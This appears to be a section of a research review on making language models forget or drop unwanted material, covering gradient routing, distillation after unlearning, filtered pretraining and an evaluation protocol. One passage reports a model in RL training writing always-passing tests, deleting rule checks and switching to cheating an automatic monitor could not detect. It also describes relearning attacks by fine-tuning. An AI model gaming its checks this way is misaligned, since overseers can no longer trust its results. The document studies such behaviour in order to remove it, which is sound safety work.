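Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. With gradient routing, once the reserved weights handle Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish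 text mostly updates those weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its 800-million-parameter model had a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer could keep the virology module for a virologist and remove it for everyone else. One training run replaced five filtered ones, and the results stayed close to those from filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. With a module removed, the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, but the test used only about half a million tokens per subject.

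Unlike these experiments, which removed knowledge, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, removed a behaviour while fine-tuning an existing model. They trained Qwen3-8B on a version of Countdown in which the model writes both its solution and the code that tests it. The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the check on the rules, or substituting an easier problem. An automatic monitor detected only the first of these.

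When Ward and colleagues lowered the reward for cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to delete the check instead, and did so in about 26% of its responses. With gradient routing, they left the reward unchanged, and responses the monitor caught updated only a removable set of added neurons. The model cheated in up to 38% of responses during training, always in the way the monitor could detect, because that cheating was still rewarded. After the researchers deleted the added neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the models solved fewer puzzles.

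Routing can also remove wanted skills. Responses the monitor doesn't flag update both sets of weights, so part of the intended skill may end up in the neurons the developer deletes. And if the model starts cheating in every response, it has no honest ones to learn from. In six smaller environments, routing often left the model worse at the intended task than a simple reward penalty did. The main experiments measured cheating straight after deletion, so they don't show whether the cheating would return quickly under later fine-tuning.

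### Moving the behaviour to a fresh model

A developer who has suppressed a behaviour in a model can make the suppression last longer through distillation, which means training a new model to copy the suppressed one. The new model starts from random weights and learns to match the suppressed model's output probabilities.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why matching outputs is not enough to make removal last. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since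 all three models behaved alike before fine-tuning, the difference must lie in their weights.

The same approach worked when the teacher was a model that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, by ordinary methods. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never seen the material.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it. They replaced each weight θ with

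(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β sets the size of the noise. With θ = 0.8, α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.5, the new weight is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. They then trained the damaged model to imitate its undamaged version. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

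The student also copies the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher was meant to keep its ability to add and subtract, but RMU cut its accuracy on those tasks to 62%, while another unlearning method left it at 80%. The student of the RMU teacher also resisted relearning less well.

A developer could distil a model in the same way after latent blocking, which might discard any partly formed misalignment in the weights, but these experiments didn't test that. The student would also have to learn from answers that include the narrow bad advice, and such data can cause emergent misalignment.

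### Keeping the material out of pretraining

Filtering removes the unwanted material from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it weakened two other safeguards that were also tested.

Filtering adds little computation, but it can discard a lot of useful text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents. Fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous, and it removes over 8% of the training data.

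In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update that raised the model's error on some of the removed text. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

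The table gives results for models with about one billion parameters. The last three columns show the change in error relative to the unfiltered model, so a high number is good in the medicine column and bad in the other two. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Medical questions | Biology questions | General text |
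|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 |

Suppression made relearning take about 20 times as much text as filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest model, which has 113 million parameters. It also damaged biology knowledge less than RMU or token filtering did, and the extra updates add about 2% to the number of training steps. However, relearning still takes only two million tokens, about 0.01% of the pretraining text, so anyone with the weights could undo the protection with little training.

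Undoing filtering took 85 million tokens of fine-tuning in the Wikipedia experiment and only 0.1 million here, mostly because the targets differ. In the Wikipedia experiment, the fine-tuned model had to match one trained extensively on the same kind of biology article. Here it had to match a model trained on web pages, and a little training on the style of medical papers probably closes much of that gap. Token counts are therefore only comparable within one experiment.

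Filtering is also harder for misalignment than for medicine. If the persona explanation of emergent misalignment is right, a model learns about villains and liars from novels, history and news. Removing all such text would do far more damage than removing articles on one subject, and the model might then fail to recognise deception.

### A measurement protocol

To evaluate any of these designs, a developer needs to train at least three models from the same starting weights and on the same data: one with the method, one without it, and one with the method applied to a random component of the same size. Each needs several training runs. The following tests would catch most of the failures described so far.

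1. Measure the target behaviour on questions that played no part in choosing the component. Use many different questions, because rewording a few adds little. Kaczér and colleagues used 24 prompts, but these were eight questions in three formats, so a single odd question could move the result by up to 12.5 percentage points. Count refusals and incoherent answers separately, and check that the model learned its intended task.

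2. Test the closest behaviours that the model should keep. For medicine, Glarou and Jaggi used biology. For refusals, the equivalent is harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with harmful requests in other domains.

3. Test general ability with written answers as well as multiple-choice exams. Include a harmless task that contradicts the model's existing habits, since the swapped operators revealed a cost of the KL penalty that the Faroese questions missed.

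4. Try to read the concept from the activations with the original probe, a newly trained linear probe and a newly trained nonlinear one. If any of them succeeds, test for reliance by changing the concept in the input and checking whether the output changes.

5. Continue training for several epochs with the constraint in force, and repeat the first test after each. A penalty that stays near zero is no substitute for this test.

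6. Remove the constraint and fine-tune separate copies on the original bad data, on related data and on ordinary chat. Do the same with a comparable model that never had the behaviour. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest return, which is the right choice if an attacker might do the fine-tuning.

7. Put unrelated questions into the format of the training data. If the method used an instruction or an added direction during training, put that back too, and try prompts with a similar meaning.
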